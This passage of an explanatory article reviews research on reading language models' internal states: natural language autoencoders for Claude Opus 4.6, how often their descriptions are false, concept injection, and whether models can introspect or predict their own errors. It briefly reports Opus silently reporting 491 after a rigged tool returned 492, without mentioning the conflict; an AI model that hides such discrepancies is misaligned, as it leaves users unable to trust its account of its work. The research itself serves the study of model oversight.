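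The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line was about grabbing a carrot, and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words, then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering direction. With strong enough steering, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

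In another case, the descriptions helped explain a single answer. The researchers asked Opus to solve a sum by running code, but rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed those for numbers ending in 92.

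Descriptions can also suggest where in training a fault began. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of their internal states referred to that language long before the reply began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. These examples fit the explanation well, but a full test would require retraining the model without them.

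### How many of the claims are false

To measure errors in the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out claims about the text Opus 4.6 had been reading and check them against that text. Researchers outside Anthropic who later tested the method report that in this check the text supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details.

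Many of the false claims were related to the subject of the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives one of the stranger examples, a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm what they find with other methods.

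The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much to test any single claim reliably.

These checks cover only claims about the text, and a claim can be false about the text but true of the activation. Suppose a description at the end of the question about Karpathy included the claim that the text mentioned the ImageNet paper. That would be false, but Haiku might already have been representing the paper's title as a possible answer. The verbalizer might also produce a correct guess about the text when the activation does not contain that information. The error rates for claims about the text therefore don't show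 how often claims about the model's internal state are wrong.

### Why good reconstruction allows false sentences

The reconstruction score applies to the description as a whole, so it can be high even if some sentences are false. Suppose the topic accounts for 96% of the variance in activations, and the model's confidence in its answer accounts for the other 4%. A verbalizer that always describes the topic correctly but writes "sure" or "unsure" at random can still score 0.96.

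The system that writes the descriptions could even score a perfect 1 by always writing "unsure" when the model is sure and "sure" when it is not, because the reconstructor would learn to swap the two words. Less extreme falsehoods can also help the score. If a description names the wrong king of the right dynasty, the reconstructor can infer the dynasty from the name.

The outside researchers used Qwen2.5 7B to test how far this can go. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another from initial descriptions that they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. A Claude model then judged whether the claims in the resulting descriptions were true of the text.

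| Starting descriptions | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after | Final reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one wrote almost nothing true. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained using only the final paragraph of each starting description, which is about that last word, still scored 0.67. A few correct words can apparently give the reconstructor most of the information it needs.

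Irrelevant content was much less persistent. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting description, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. When they instead wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions, fewer than 1% still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Descriptions have limited length, so words that don't help the reconstruction take space from words that do. This limit doesn't push training to remove a false statement that helps the reconstructor identify the topic.

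The experiment used a small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's Qwen run. Opus 4.6's descriptions were much more accurate, so the 7.6% may not be typical of larger models. But the Opus autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which is another sign that the score is a poor guide to whether descriptions are accurate.

For a false birthday, a researcher could read the descriptions of the model's internal states at the last few tokens before it wrote "3 July". If several descriptions mentioned an unfamiliar name, the researcher would have reason to test whether the model had registered the name as unfamiliar. The descriptions would not prove this, because the verbalizer is also a language model and could infer that another model would probably not recognise an obscure name. The researcher could then change "unfamiliar" to "well known" in the description, build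 a steering direction from the edit and measure whether the model became less likely to abstain. As with other kinds of steering, a change in the model's behaviour would not establish what happened in the original run.

### When a report counts as introspection

If a model could observe its own internal states, its explanations might be more than imitation. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Gemini's account of how it wrote the elephant poem fails this test, because imitation explains the account better than the process that produced the poem does.

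Comșa and Shanahan accept a different case, in which Gemini estimates its own sampling temperature. They asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement. They offer these exchanges as illustrations and did not measure how often Gemini is right.

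Another model could have reached the same judgement by reading the sentence. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore also requires that the state influence the report inside the model, not only through text the model has already written. Lindsey further requires the model to represent that it is in the state. Otherwise, an impulse to write the word "love" could produce "I am thinking about love" without the model recognizing the impulse.

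The difference matters when a model reports how confident it is. Suppose a model writes out ten answers to a question, sees that they differ and reports that it is unsure. This is introspection by Comșa and Shanahan's definition but not by Lindsey's. The report may be just as useful to the person asking, but anyone who read the ten answers could have written it. The model could have an advantage over an outside reader only if its report drew on its internal states directly, not through the written answers.

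### Injected concepts

A model's report of an internal state is hard to check when nobody knows what the state is, so Lindsey created a known state. To find a direction for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this direction to the model's activations during a different conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

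A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, because once it had written "dust", it could have noticed from its own text that something was wrong. With the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injection. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

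In one failed trial, Opus denied detecting anything after Lindsey injected "ocean", then added that the ocean was calm. Successful replies often included details that nobody can check, such as how the injected thought felt. When Lindsey injected random directions at a higher strength, Opus detected them in only 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no clear pattern. In those 9 trials, Opus may have correctly detected a disturbance but made up its content.

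The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of false answers, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if Opus had written it. When asked about the word, Opus normally called it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the "bread" direction into the activations before the word, Opus accepted the word as intentional. Its reply therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. But the reply was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention. So an internal state can cause a report that still gives the wrong reason for an answer.

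### When the question changes the state

Injection is artificial, so it does not show how well models report states that arise in ordinary use. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied such reports in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. During long conversations, they asked each model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with readings from linear probes for the same four concepts, taken before and after the question.

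In the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe score before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, on average, while the score after the question explained 13.6%. The question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, as did a question about the length of the previous reply.

Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, so the ratings seem to depend on these directions. But the rating was most closely associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of the 32. A happiness rating could therefore have an internal cause without measuring how happy the model was before the question, or even happiness specifically.

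Martorell and Bianchi did not test confidence, which may differ from what they did test, since Gemma's confidence signal forms before any request for a rating. Researchers could still use their method to check, by recording an error probe's score before and after asking a model how sure it is, then seeing which score better matches the stated confidence.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another test for introspection is whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of an answer. The paper reports that these models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did after training on the same facts about it.

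The advantage had limits. The models were poor at predicting certain properties of long answers, and they were no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. The second failure matters for explaining errors because a misleading hint can cause a wrong answer, as it did in Haiku's cosine calculation.

In a related test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. The training improved each model's predictions about itself, but the other model, given the same training, predicted that behaviour just as well.

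Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model could predict itself well without introspecting, because when two models differ in many ways, each will tend to predict itself better than it predicts the other. A fair comparison requires a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training.

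They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A model's direct preference is

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. The researchers also asked the model in words which sentence was acceptable. If the model were consulting its own probabilities, its replies should have matched them better than they matched a near-twin's.

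In Song and colleagues' experiments, models' replies did not reliably reflect their own preferences, either about grammar or about which word should come next. The models mostly judged the grammar correctly, yet the correlation between their replies and their own preferences never exceeded 0.25. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Looking Inward*, which trained its models to predict their own behavior, because Song and colleagues' models had no such training. But it shows that a model can answer a question about language correctly without using the probabilities that guide its own writing.

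### Does a model predict its own errors better than an outsider?

The most relevant test of a model's stated confidence is whether the model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of them would answer MMLU questions correctly.

When the models were given the answers, Qwen predicted correctness better than Llama did, even for Llama's own answers. Qwen contains more information about the subject matter, so it can more easily detect a wrong answer. To remove this advantage, the researchers gave the models only the questions. Llama's predictions about its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time.

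These accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would do about as well. AUROC would avoid this problem. However, Xiao and colleagues report similar patterns in other models and without training.

Qwen3 8B was also trained on records of how eight models had performed. Its predictions had an AUROC 0.265 higher than confidence scores based on Llama 3 70B's own token probabilities. The comparison was uneven because only Qwen3 8B had learned from past results, but it still shows that good predictions of a model's errors can come from outside that model.

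Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own correctness that another model's hidden states lack. They trained probes on either the model's own activations at the end of a question or another model's, to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Across all questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed also helped predict whether the other would. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

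The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own activations than with the best alternative from another model, averaged over layers.

| Model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, models disagree | Mathematics, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

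All four models had a small but statistically significant advantage on trivia when they disagreed, and none had one in mathematics. The trivia advantage first appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether the particular model has retrieved a fact. Mathematical difficulty depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

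The advantage is real but not very useful. The published figures imply that probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on the disputed trivia questions, which is close to chance. The selection of questions may also exaggerate the gap. Only one of the two models was right on each of these questions, so signs in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed are misleading when used to predict whether Llama will.

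An accurate confidence rating is therefore weak evidence of introspection. A model might state 5% for its guess at Adam Kalai's birthday because most models get the birthdays of computer scientists wrong. To test for introspection, researchers could train two copies of a model on text that differs only in which birthdays it includes. Each copy would see a question without an answer and estimate its own chance of being right and the other copy's. If each copy predicted its own success more accurately than the other copy's on birthdays that only one of them had learned, the difference would have to come from its own stored knowledge, because the question would be the same for both.
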